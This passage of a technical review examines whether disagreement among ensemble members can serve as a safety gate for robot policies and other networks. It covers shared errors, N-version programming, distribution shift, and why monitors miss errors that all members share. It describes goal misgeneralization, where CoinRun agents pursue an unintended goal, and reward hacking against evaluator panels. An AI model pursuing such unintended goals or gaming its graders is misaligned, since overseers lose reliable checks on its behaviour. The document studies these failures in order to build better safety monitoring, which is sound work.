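A score with an upper limit has the opposite weakness. DECU, which compares velocities at a single late point, cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of ensemble members. When *Coherent Moment Propagation* tested a robot policy with increasingly vague instructions, DECU was already at this limit, so it could not rise.

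That study avoided training a second policy by drawing its alternative policies from a distribution over one trained policy's last-layer weights. It also proved that each alternative must keep the same weights for the whole calculation. Suppose a change in the weights shifts each of T steps by e/T. The shifts add up to e if the weights stay fixed, but they partly cancel if new weights are drawn independently at each step, which reduces the variance to 1/T of its correct value. BayesDiff, an older method, in effect redraws the weights at each step, and its variance estimate was 1/46 of the correct value in a 100-step test.

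Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, reran the main scores on SmolVLA with ten long household tasks in simulation. The table gives the rank correlation between a score at the start of a task and the failure rate on that task, with the original values alongside:

| Score | What it measures | Römer and colleagues | Keller and colleagues |
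|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | Velocity differences along the path | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GU | Variance of chunks that start from the same noise | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Action distance | Distance between chunks from separate noise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DECU | Velocity differences at one late point | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Chunk entropy | Spread of one policy's own chunks | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Kernel variance | Distance from the training observations | not tested | 0.77 |
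| Demonstration count | How few demonstrations the task has | not tested | 0.82 |

Much of this fits the obstacle example. The spread of one policy's chunks includes all the valid ways to do a task, so it predicts failure poorly, and plain action distance also reflects some of that spread. On FastWAM, a policy about ten times larger, Römer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.12 for action distance and 0.44 for VFD.

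But counting demonstrations did at least as well as any of these scores. At the start of the experiment, three of the ten tasks had demonstrations in the training data and seven had none, so a score could do well just by identifying the seven. A gate also has to detect dangerous moments within a task. When Keller and colleagues compared starting positions within the same task, after more training, VFD had an AUROC of only 0.55. Part of the reason is chance, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same start, though a score taken during the run can use more information.

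### Disagreement about the future

A gate that reacts only to the current action may close too late, as the 2018 car showed. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use dynamics models to look further ahead. They start with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A latent safety filter uses these predictions to calculate each state's safety value, the smallest safety margin along the best available route from that state. If a proposed action would lead to a state whose value is too low, a fallback policy takes over and steers for safety.

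This works only if the predictions are right. In one example, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a dangerous area. When the world model predicted a path into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe position, and the filter would have let the action through. The predicted state looked ordinary, so the filter has to check whether the combination of state and action was familiar, not just the predicted state.

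Seo and colleagues therefore train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. These form a deep ensemble, and their disagreement u is the entropy-based score from the previous section, calculated with a variant called Rényi entropy that has an exact formula for mixtures of bell curves. If ℓ(z) is the ordinary safety margin of state z, ε the threshold and κ a positive constant, the new margin is

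min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

The margin turns negative if the state is a known failure or if the members disagree too much about how the system would reach it. Because the safety value accounts for the whole trajectory, the filter also avoids actions that are predictable now but lead to unpredictable ones later.

In one test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 runs, the policy alone failed 41% of the time, an ordinary safety filter reduced this to 30%, and adding disagreement to the filter reduced it to 20%. The success rates were 58%, 68% and 72%, respectively. With disagreement added, the filter also overrode 38% of actions instead of 7%, and 8% of runs timed out instead of 1%.

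When the score included the noise, slightly fewer runs failed (18%), but 28% timed out and only 54% succeeded. Two methods that trained value estimates to be pessimistic, without measuring uncertainty, failed in 33% and 41% of runs. These results are good evidence for comparing predictions and for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, at least in this task.

The fallback needs checking as well. A version for a real robot arm playing Jenga halts the arm if the members also disagree about the fallback's action. New block colours did not trigger a halt as long as the predictions stayed reliable, but more drastic image changes did. Seo and colleagues concede that the filter cannot guarantee safety and that predictions can be wrong even for familiar actions.

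### Different responses for different causes

Halting and handing over to a fallback are suitable responses to almost any cause. Kumar and colleagues argue that a robot can do better if it distinguishes corrupted sensor readings from a mismatch between its learned model and the physical world. Their system computes two scores for a simulated arm. The first measures how far the current readings are from those in normal operation. When this score is high, the system averages five new readings. The second measures how far the arm and cube's actual movement differed from what the dynamics models predicted. When this score is high, the system reduces every action by 30%.

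Noisy readings could also raise the prediction error and trigger the wrong response. To prevent this, the team trained the dynamics models on clean and noisy readings, always with the true movement as the correct answer. Under sensor noise alone, the prediction score then exceeded its threshold on only 1.8% of time steps.

The table shows how often the arm lifted the cube, in per cent, over 1,000 attempts per condition:

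| Response | Normal | Sensor noise | Cube twice as heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always average new readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always weaken actions | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Both responses if either score is high | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| A separate response for each score | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

Responding in the wrong way can be worse than not responding. Weakening the actions did not correct noisy readings and made success less likely. With the heavy cube, the policy did slightly worse with a single combined alarm than it did unaided.

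The gains under sensor noise are probably overstated, because the simulator took the five new readings from the arm's true state at a frozen moment, which a real robot cannot do. Weaker actions also would not suit every machine. A policy that balances a pole on a cart may need to push at full force to keep the pole up.

Kumar and colleagues' prediction score, which they call epistemic, compares the average prediction of the five models with what happened. It does not measure disagreement between the models. This comparison is more useful for the heavy cube because all five models learned from the original cube. They may well agree on how the heavy one should move, and only its actual movement shows that they are wrong. But a gate that relies on this score cannot stop the first wrong action, because the cube moves only after the action is taken.

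## Why can every member agree and be wrong?

Any ensemble can agree on a wrong answer, as the five dynamics models could with the heavier cube. A gate is meant to stop actions that are far from the right one, but disagreement only measures how far the members' outputs are from one another.

### Shared and private errors

The five steering angles used earlier average 3 degrees and have a disagreement of 1.2. If the best angle is 3 degrees, the average is exactly right. If it is 13 degrees, the average is off by 10, but the disagreement is still 1.2.

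It helps to split each member's error in two. Let the error of member m be

eₘ = c + uₘ

where c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and uₘ is the member's private error. Suppose that all of these vary from input to input, independently of one another and with an average of zero. Averaging the outputs of M members shrinks the private errors but leaves the shared error as it was:

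expected squared error of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/M

The shared error moves every output by the same amount, so it drops out of the disagreement:

expected disagreement = (M − 1)/M · Var(u)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive both formulas for panels of language models that grade answers, but they apply equally to controllers. For five members, they give:

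| Shared variance | Private variance | Squared error of one member | Expected disagreement | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The ensemble whose members agree more is about five times worse. If the two rows instead described two kinds of input to a single ensemble, a gate with a threshold of 2 would usually open on the inputs with large errors and close on those with small ones.

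Training more members does little to reduce an error they all share. Going from five members to 100 would cut the squared error from 0.8 to 0.04 if all the error were private, but only from 4.2 to 4.01 with a shared variance of 4. Five members with that much shared error are no more accurate than 1.2 independent members would be. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four real judges is equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

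The table also illustrates an identity that holds for any ensemble on any input. The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their disagreement, so the table has 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 and 4 − 3.2 = 0.8. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-model version and points out that models can agree closely without being accurate. If the members' errors stayed the same, more disagreement would mean a better average, which is the opposite of what a gate assumes. High disagreement is a warning only if the members' mean squared error increases by more than the disagreement does, which may well happen but does not follow from the mathematics.

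A more elaborate score does not avoid the problem. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proposes one that adjusts each member's probabilities according to how much the members vary, and proves that the resulting epistemic uncertainty is zero whenever all members make the same prediction, however many members there are.

### Bias and the incomplete estimate

Statisticians call this kind of systematic error bias. Jiménez and colleagues argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave out bias. They count bias as epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced by better models or more data. An ensemble's spread cannot include bias, because measuring it requires knowing the right answers.

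Even a large neural network that can represent almost any function can have non-negligible bias. Jiménez and colleagues argue that training data is always finite, and that engineers restrain networks during training to stop them from fitting noise. Both can pull every network away from the true function.

Their running example is a deep ensemble trained on the artificial curve described earlier. The left part of the curve is hard to learn but has almost no noise, while the right part is simple but noisy. The ensemble failed to follow the curve on the left, but its members agreed there, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was high, although there was hardly any randomness in that part.

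The training loss pulls the predicted variance towards the typical squared error, so a consistent error can appear as aleatoric uncertainty. If the noise has variance s² and the predicted mean is off by b, the typical squared error is s² + b². A constant error of 2 degrees on a road with no randomness would therefore add 4 to the predicted variance. A gate that ignores aleatoric uncertainty would miss this sign of the error. Including it would help only with errors that show up in training. If all the members fit the training data but make the same mistake elsewhere, neither the predicted variance nor the disagreement between members has to rise.

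For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and combining several methods that measure different things.

### Why a better statistic would not help

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation can recover the members' shared error from their outputs without outside information or further assumptions. In their setting, the members are judges, and each judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus that judge's error. If we add to the true quality any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, and subtract the same quantity from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same.

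Suppose five language-model judges each give a long answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 6 and all five judges may overrate long answers by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish them. The same argument applies to an ensemble of policies if we replace the answer's quality with the correct steering angle and the scores with the angles the policies choose.

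The outside information could be an anchor, a separate measurement of the true quality, such as a program that checks answers to maths problems. If the anchor is noisy, with error variance τ², the estimated shared error rises by τ² and the disagreement does not change. Two anchors with independent errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two other language models as possible anchors, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

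A robot can use the result of an action as its anchor, like the system that compared the cube's predicted and actual movement. The result comes after the action, so it can help a gate only with later actions.

Shared errors do more damage when a system searches for high scores, because the search favours actions that the members jointly overrate. Suppose a controller picks the action with the highest average estimate from K actions. If the average's error has variance v and the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln K). With 32 actions, this limit is 5.4 for the ensemble with mostly shared error and 2.4 for the one with only private error, even though the members of the first ensemble disagree less.

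With an anchor, we can measure how much of the error is shared. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models imitate survey respondents in 12 countries and compared the results with real answers to 60 questions. Fifty-eight percent of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six. Zerhoudi then used seven of the countries to estimate the constant part of the shared error for each question, and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the disagreement scores did not change.

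### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source is common data. If a labelling mistake or a gap is in the training set, every member learns from it.

A shared training objective can also lead members to the same mistake, as when the policies trained on squared error all steer straight at the obstacle. More data from the same drivers would only make the policies agree more closely.

Ensemble members with the same architecture have the same limits on what they can learn. The policy that balanced a pole on a cart did not receive the cart's mass as an input, so no copy of it could have responded to the mass directly. Such members also tend to generalize in the same way where training data is missing. In the extreme case, called epistemic collapse, they compute nearly the same function.

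The hardest source of shared error to notice is a misleading cue, a feature that appeared with the right answer throughout training but is not the reason for it. Neural networks tend to prefer the simplest pattern that works. In an example from *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), networks trained on images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph rely on the digit and ignore the photograph.

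This preference can leave an ensemble no better than its members. In one test in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), the training data contained a simple but unreliable feature alongside more complex ones. Every network relied on the simple feature and made mistakes on the same cases, so combining them did not help. When the data had several equally simple features, different networks relied on different ones and the ensemble did improve. Random starting weights can therefore produce useful diversity when several features are similarly simple, but perhaps not when one is much simpler than the rest.

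### The agents that ran past the coin

A misleading cue can also give a policy the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skillfully. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the test on 50,000 new levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a script that only moved right.

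The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level. If some agents had learned one goal and some the other, an ensemble of them would have disagreed once the coin was placed elsewhere. But Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across training runs with different random seeds, so the ensemble members would probably all have run past the coin.

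It is also not always clear which behaviour counts as the mistake. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so low disagreement would show only that the networks tend to favour the same feature.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a gate that handed control from a CoinRun agent to a second agent when the first agent's uncertainty was high. The second agent had trained with randomly placed coins. They tried five uncertainty scores, all based on the first agent's probabilities for its next action. Each score led to more coins than no help, but fewer than asking for help equally often at random moments. The agent rarely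 asked for help when it reached the misplaced coin, and made most of its requests at the far wall, where the coin used to be.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained other networks on the new levels to decide when to ask for help. One that received the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. One that received only the original agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without. Those features seem not to represent the coin, probably because the agent never needed it to earn its reward. No score computed from such features can react to the coin's position. The experiment used a single agent, but an ensemble would have the same problem if all its members had learned to ignore the coin.

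### An older test, with computer programs

Engineers faced this problem before deep learning, in N-version programming, where several teams independently write the same program from one specification and a computer runs all the versions and compares their outputs. By the mid-1980s, disagreement between versions served as a safety gate. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and if their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, signals turned red when two programs gave different results.

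The case for this method assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million more.

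Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed.

Some parts of the task were difficult for everyone. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding can make that comparison wrong in borderline cases. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities.

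Two programs can fail on the same test without giving the same wrong answer. The 180-degree fault made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37 of those same tests. On the other 194, comparing the two outputs would have revealed the fault. Knight and Leveson also stressed that they had tested a single application, and that the method could still be useful, though less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently.

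Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. They found 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Joint failures occurred across programming languages and across AI tools. Majority voting among three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, and it worked best against faults that only one program had. The worst single program failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three failed 419 times, on tests where at least two of its programs were wrong.

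Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that failures are independent at the very low failure rates the most critical systems require.

### Ways to make members differ

If independent training is not enough, engineers can try to force more variety among the members. The available methods deal with different sources of shared error:

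| Method | Shared errors it may expose | Shared errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | Those that depend on a few training examples | Cues that hold in every example, limits of the architecture or objective |
| Randomized prior functions | Members extrapolating alike far from the data | Errors in the data, features that every member ignores |
| Training to disagree on unlabelled inputs | Misleading cues that fail on some of those inputs | Wrong labels, situations that those inputs do not include |
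| Different architectures | Limits of a single design | Errors in the data or objective, strong cues |
| Different data sources | Gaps, mistakes and cues specific to one source | Whatever the sources have in common |

If only one training example shows that a cue is unreliable, more than a third of the resamples will typically omit that example, and the members trained on those resamples may disagree with the rest. The CoinRun training levels contained no such example, so the cue would have looked reliable in every resample.

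A randomized prior function is a second network whose random weights never change. Each ensemble member gets its own, and training adjusts the member's other network so that the sum of their outputs fits the data. Near the training data, the trained network compensates for the random one, so the members agree. Far from that data, training does little to make it compensate, so the members should disagree even if ordinary networks would all extrapolate the same way. But a misplaced coin changes only a few pixels, and may barely change the output of a random network either.

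The size of the drift also depends on the scale chosen for the random functions. Young proves a similar result for the starting weights of linear models. Training leaves those weights unchanged in directions that the data do not constrain, so the disagreement there comes only from the random start. Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples this disagreement, even though the data are the same. If the training objective instead has a single best solution, every member converges to it and the disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty. Randomized priors can prevent that collapse, but the resulting score still needs a threshold based on real outcomes.

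Training members to disagree is a more direct way to deal with misleading cues. Armstrong and colleagues describe one method, DivDis, that gives a network several outputs. Training fits all of them to the training data but penalizes them for making related predictions on additional, unlabelled inputs. If one output follows the misleading cue, this penalty pushes another toward a different pattern.

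Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with their company's algorithm. It used images from 50 levels with the coin in random places, but no information about rewards in those levels. The algorithm produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at two images. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses, without human choice, got it in 65.4%.

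The most useful part of this result for a gate is the pair of hypotheses, which differ on exactly the levels where ordinary agents run past the coin. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to check. The method also needs unlabelled inputs, some of which must be free of the misleading cue, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023). Someone must therefore have collected images from the new conditions in advance, but a gate is most valuable in conditions that nobody expected.

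The same paper cites evidence that using different architectures does not help when a misleading cue is strong. Using different data sources is more promising, because they can include cases where the cue no longer predicts the right behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, their agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

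These experiments corrected the policy instead of making copies of it disagree, and correction is usually preferable. Such varied data is more useful for training every member to be correct than for training one member to contradict the others. Training members on separate sources makes more sense when nobody knows which source is reliable.

The stage of training at which members start to differ also matters. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before fine-tuning, the final stage of training, but the members still shared some failures. Robot policies that start from the same pre-trained model and differ only in fine-tuning probably have the less effective kind of diversity.

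### Does a gate need more than a ranking?

Disagreement might still work as a gate, because a gate only needs to give higher scores to more dangerous inputs, not estimate the total error. In the model at the start of this section, shared and private errors are independent, which may be too pessimistic. If some inputs are harder than others, both kinds of error should be larger on them, and disagreement would rank inputs correctly even though it measures only the private error.

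The best evidence for this reply comes from Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*. They trained many copies of several image classifiers and compared the copies' variance on each test image with their squared bias, the squared distance between the average prediction and the correct label. On a logarithmic scale, the two rose together, and a straight line explained at least 97.7% of the variation. The pattern was clear for large networks but not for very small ones.

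However, the close match holds only for images that the networks classified correctly. On misclassified images, the squared bias was larger than the variance, so the score understated the error on the images that a gate should stop. High variance thus reliably indicated high bias, but bias could also be high when variance was low.

Chen and colleagues prove that bias and variance match if the networks are well calibrated. Suppose a share p of the members votes to brake. If they are well calibrated, braking is right in a share p of such cases. The variance of the votes is p(1 − p). The average squared bias is also p(1 − p), the sum of p(1 − p)² from cases where braking is right and (1 − p)p² from cases where it is wrong. If every member votes to brake, p is 1, and calibration means that braking is always right in such cases. The calibration assumption therefore excludes the case in which every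 member agrees and is wrong. That assumption may be reasonable on data like the training data, but calibration often fails under distribution shift.

Nikolaou (2026) shows a related result in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*. For classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, the error above the unavoidable minimum depends on how much predictions vary between training runs, plus a bias term. On an artificial task with noisy labels, ranking five learning methods by this variation put them in the correct order. The ranking can be wrong when bias differs between methods.

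Shared error was large in Zerhoudi's survey predictions, but disagreement still helped identify errors of more than ten percentage points. Its AUROC was 0.71 for a single country's answers and 0.87 for the difference between two countries. Much of the shared error was the same in every country and cancelled in the difference, which could explain the higher AUROC. It is probably not the whole explanation, because subtracting the constant shared error from single-country predictions did not improve their AUROC.

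Even the ranking with an AUROC of 0.87 left many errors. Among the differences that the survey data could confirm or refute, 63.7% were off by more than ten points. Having people check the fifth with the most disagreement reduced this to 54.8%. Disagreement worked well for choosing what people should check first, but too many errors remained to trust a difference just because the disagreement was low.

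Ranking situations by disagreement can also stop tracking error when behaviour changes. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five copies of a model that predicts future images in a compressed form. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 when they were random. Combining disagreement with a measure of how familiar the situation was gave a better overall ranking than disagreement alone.

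## Does disagreement rise when conditions change?

A gate's threshold usually comes from runs in familiar conditions. If conditions change and errors become more common, the gate can react only if the ensemble's disagreement score rises too. Most evidence on whether it does comes from predictors, such as image classifiers and forecasting networks, because researchers can alter their inputs in a controlled way and check every answer.

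### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as blur, each at five intensities. The damage did not change the correct labels, so this was a covariate shift.

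They compared an ensemble of ten networks to a single network, dropout, and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw class scores by one constant, chosen so that the network's confidence fits held-out examples.

Their measure of calibration groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If a network gives 90% confidence to a group of images and labels 70% of them correctly, that group has a gap of 0.20. The table gives this calibration error for the median damaged test set, and the level that a quarter of the damaged test sets exceeded:

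| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly damaged images but lost much of its advantage as the damage increased. The ensemble performed best on heavily damaged images, but its calibration and accuracy still got worse, as did those of every other method tested.

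The results on other kinds of data were less uniform. When Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on newsgroup posts about ten topics and tested them on posts about ten others, only the ensemble's uncertainty was consistently higher on the new topics. On a set of 37 million online advertisements, they simulated shift by replacing some input values at random. The ensemble still ranked the ads better than a single network did at most levels of shift, but it was no better calibrated, with a median error of 0.100 against the single network's 0.097. In a test on DNA sequences, they mixed known types of bacteria with unknown ones. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, which a gate set at that threshold would have let through, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

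These figures all concern the ensemble's averaged prediction. Its confidence falls when the members disagree, but also when each member becomes less confident. The benchmark does not separate these two causes, so it can't show whether disagreement caused the ensemble's advantage.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, did separate them. They measured the uncertainty of a set of class probabilities as U = 1 − Σ p², which is zero when one class has probability 1. For an ensemble, this splits exactly into two parts:

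U(average prediction) = average U of the members + variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes

In the earlier example, one member gave braking a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1. Each member has U = 0.18, and the average of their predictions has U = 0.5. The difference, 0.32, is disagreement.

Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members. They tested the ensembles on familiar images and on several shifted sets, including damaged photographs and new ones collected in the same way as the originals. The members disagreed more on the shifted images. But among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. The remaining differences were a few percent at most or not statistically significant.

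A different result was mathematically possible. Two members can each be certain of a different class, which gives each member zero uncertainty but produces a disagreement of 0.5. Unfamiliar images did not produce many such cases in these tests. The finding held for both ImageNet and the smaller photographs. It implies that a detector of unfamiliar images that already uses the members' average uncertainty would gain very little from their disagreement.

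Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that had almost the same overall score. For each image, they calculated how much each option improved on a single small network. The two sets of improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, so the ensemble mostly helped on the same images as the larger network. Ensembles were also about as accurate on shifted data as single networks with the same accuracy on familiar data. This was also true of ensembles that combined different architectures.

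This seems to conflict with the 2019 benchmark, in which Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer of a network and found no improvement under medium or heavy damage. However, Abe and colleagues chose their larger network because it matched the ensemble's accuracy, and doubling the filters may not have achieved that. They concede that such a network is not always easy to train, and still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve accuracy.

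A score that rises for an indirect reason is still useful as a gate. The result mainly weakens the case for using five networks when one network's uncertainty would have risen just as reliably. This may hold for photograph classification, where a good network is uncertain mostly about images it cannot recognize. It holds less well for robots, because the spread in a single policy's actions also reflects the different valid ways to do a task.

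### Epistemic collapse

Making networks larger can itself reduce disagreement. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a case where disagreement must fall. Suppose we sort 24 trained classifiers into groups, average the predictions within each group, and measure only the disagreement between groups. As with private errors, averaging cancels much of the variation, so two groups of twelve will nearly agree even if the individual classifiers differ widely. The score doesn't measure the differences that remain within each group.

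Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and showed them photographs of house numbers. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement was less reliable for telling house numbers from familiar images.

A single wide network may resemble one of these groups, because its output combines the contributions of many internal units. Kirsch calls this implicit ensembling. If it occurs, an ensemble of wide networks is like an ensemble of large groups, and its members should disagree less. Kirsch found this pattern in ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits. Wider networks were about as accurate as narrow ones but disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data.

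Kirsch looked for the hidden groups by searching one wide network for ten smaller ones. He switched off different weights for each, so that the ten differed as much as possible but still fitted the training data. They disagreed nearly as much as ten wide networks trained separately. This is consistent with implicit ensembling, but as Kirsch acknowledges, it does not prove that implicit ensembling causes the collapse.

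Because disagreement fell as the networks widened, a threshold set for a small policy may be far too high for a larger one. Disagreement may still rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, since the AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly with width. But Kirsch also cites a study in which similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs instead of digits became much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they grew. Engineers who enlarge a policy should therefore reset the threshold and check the ranking again.

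#### Graph networks

The collapse can be severe even in networks of ordinary size. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied graph neural networks, which process linked data such as molecules or roads. Each layer of these networks updates every node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, a process called message passing.

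One study measured how much more probability a five-member ensemble gave to the correct answers than a single network did. The gain was below 1% on classification tasks. On regression tasks, which predict a number, it was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Earlier computer vision studies had reported gains of roughly 20% on both types of task.

Even these small gains came mostly from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On two of three regression tasks, this performed almost as well as the full ensemble.

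The worst result came from PEMS, a dataset of traffic speeds in which the networks had to fill in the speed at places without a measurement. The table compares the methods by negative log-likelihood and by typical error, both of which should be low:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
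| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The constant predictor used the mean and variance of the training speeds everywhere. The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately, but it was so overconfident that the constant predictor gave the true speeds about 2.8 times as much probability density on average. A single graph network was overconfident, and disagreement among five of them should have corrected this, but the ensemble's uncertainty was low across the whole map and sometimes peaked at places in the training data. The Bayesian graph network did much better, so the failure was due to the ensemble rather than to graph networks in general.

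The team also tested distribution shift on two other datasets by training on nodes with loosely linked neighbours and testing on nodes with tightly linked ones. On one, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. The ensemble's gain over a single network stayed below 3% on that dataset and below 1% on the other.

Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into one network to check whether the members had learned the same weights. The averaged network generally performed worse than a single member, so the members had learned different weights that computed nearly the same function.

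#### Why smooth predictions limit disagreement

Part of the explanation is that message passing makes predictions at neighbouring nodes similar. Vieira and colleagues measure this with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared differences in prediction across all links. Suppose every member fits the training nodes exactly and a member's expected energy is at most ρ. Let E be the lowest energy of any set of predictions that fits those nodes.

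Each member's predictions are the ensemble mean plus a deviation. The expected energy of a member is the energy of the mean plus the expected energy of the deviation. The mean also fits the training nodes, so it uses at least E, which leaves at most ρ − E for the deviations. The deviations are zero at the training nodes and can change only a little from one node to the next, so they remain small elsewhere too:

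total variance ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

The number λ is larger when the other nodes are well connected to the training nodes.

For example, suppose a road has sensors at both ends, reading 50 and 54 km/h, and one point without a sensor in the middle. The smoothest prediction for the middle is 52 km/h, with an energy of 2² + 2² = 8. If λ is 2, as it is here, and ρ is 10, the variance there is at most 1, so the standard deviation of the members' predictions is at most 1 km/h. If an accident has slowed traffic there to 20 km/h, the predictions are wrong by about 32 km/h, far more than the members can disagree.

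### A climate forecast, where disagreement did rise

The most favourable evidence comes from forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cool counterpart, La Niña. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained networks on simulations by a climate model. The networks took in three months of data on ocean temperature, ocean heat and wind, and predicted which of four phases, from La Niña to El Niño, the Pacific would be in for each of the next 24 months.

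McAfee and Barnes trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, the first on data from 1850 to 1949, the second on 1850 to 2024 and the third on 1850 to 2098. They then tested all three on separate simulations of the whole period, under a scenario with strong warming. Before training, they subtracted the average of all the simulations from the inputs. This removed most of the warming trend, so conditions changed mainly in how much temperature, heat and wind varied around it.

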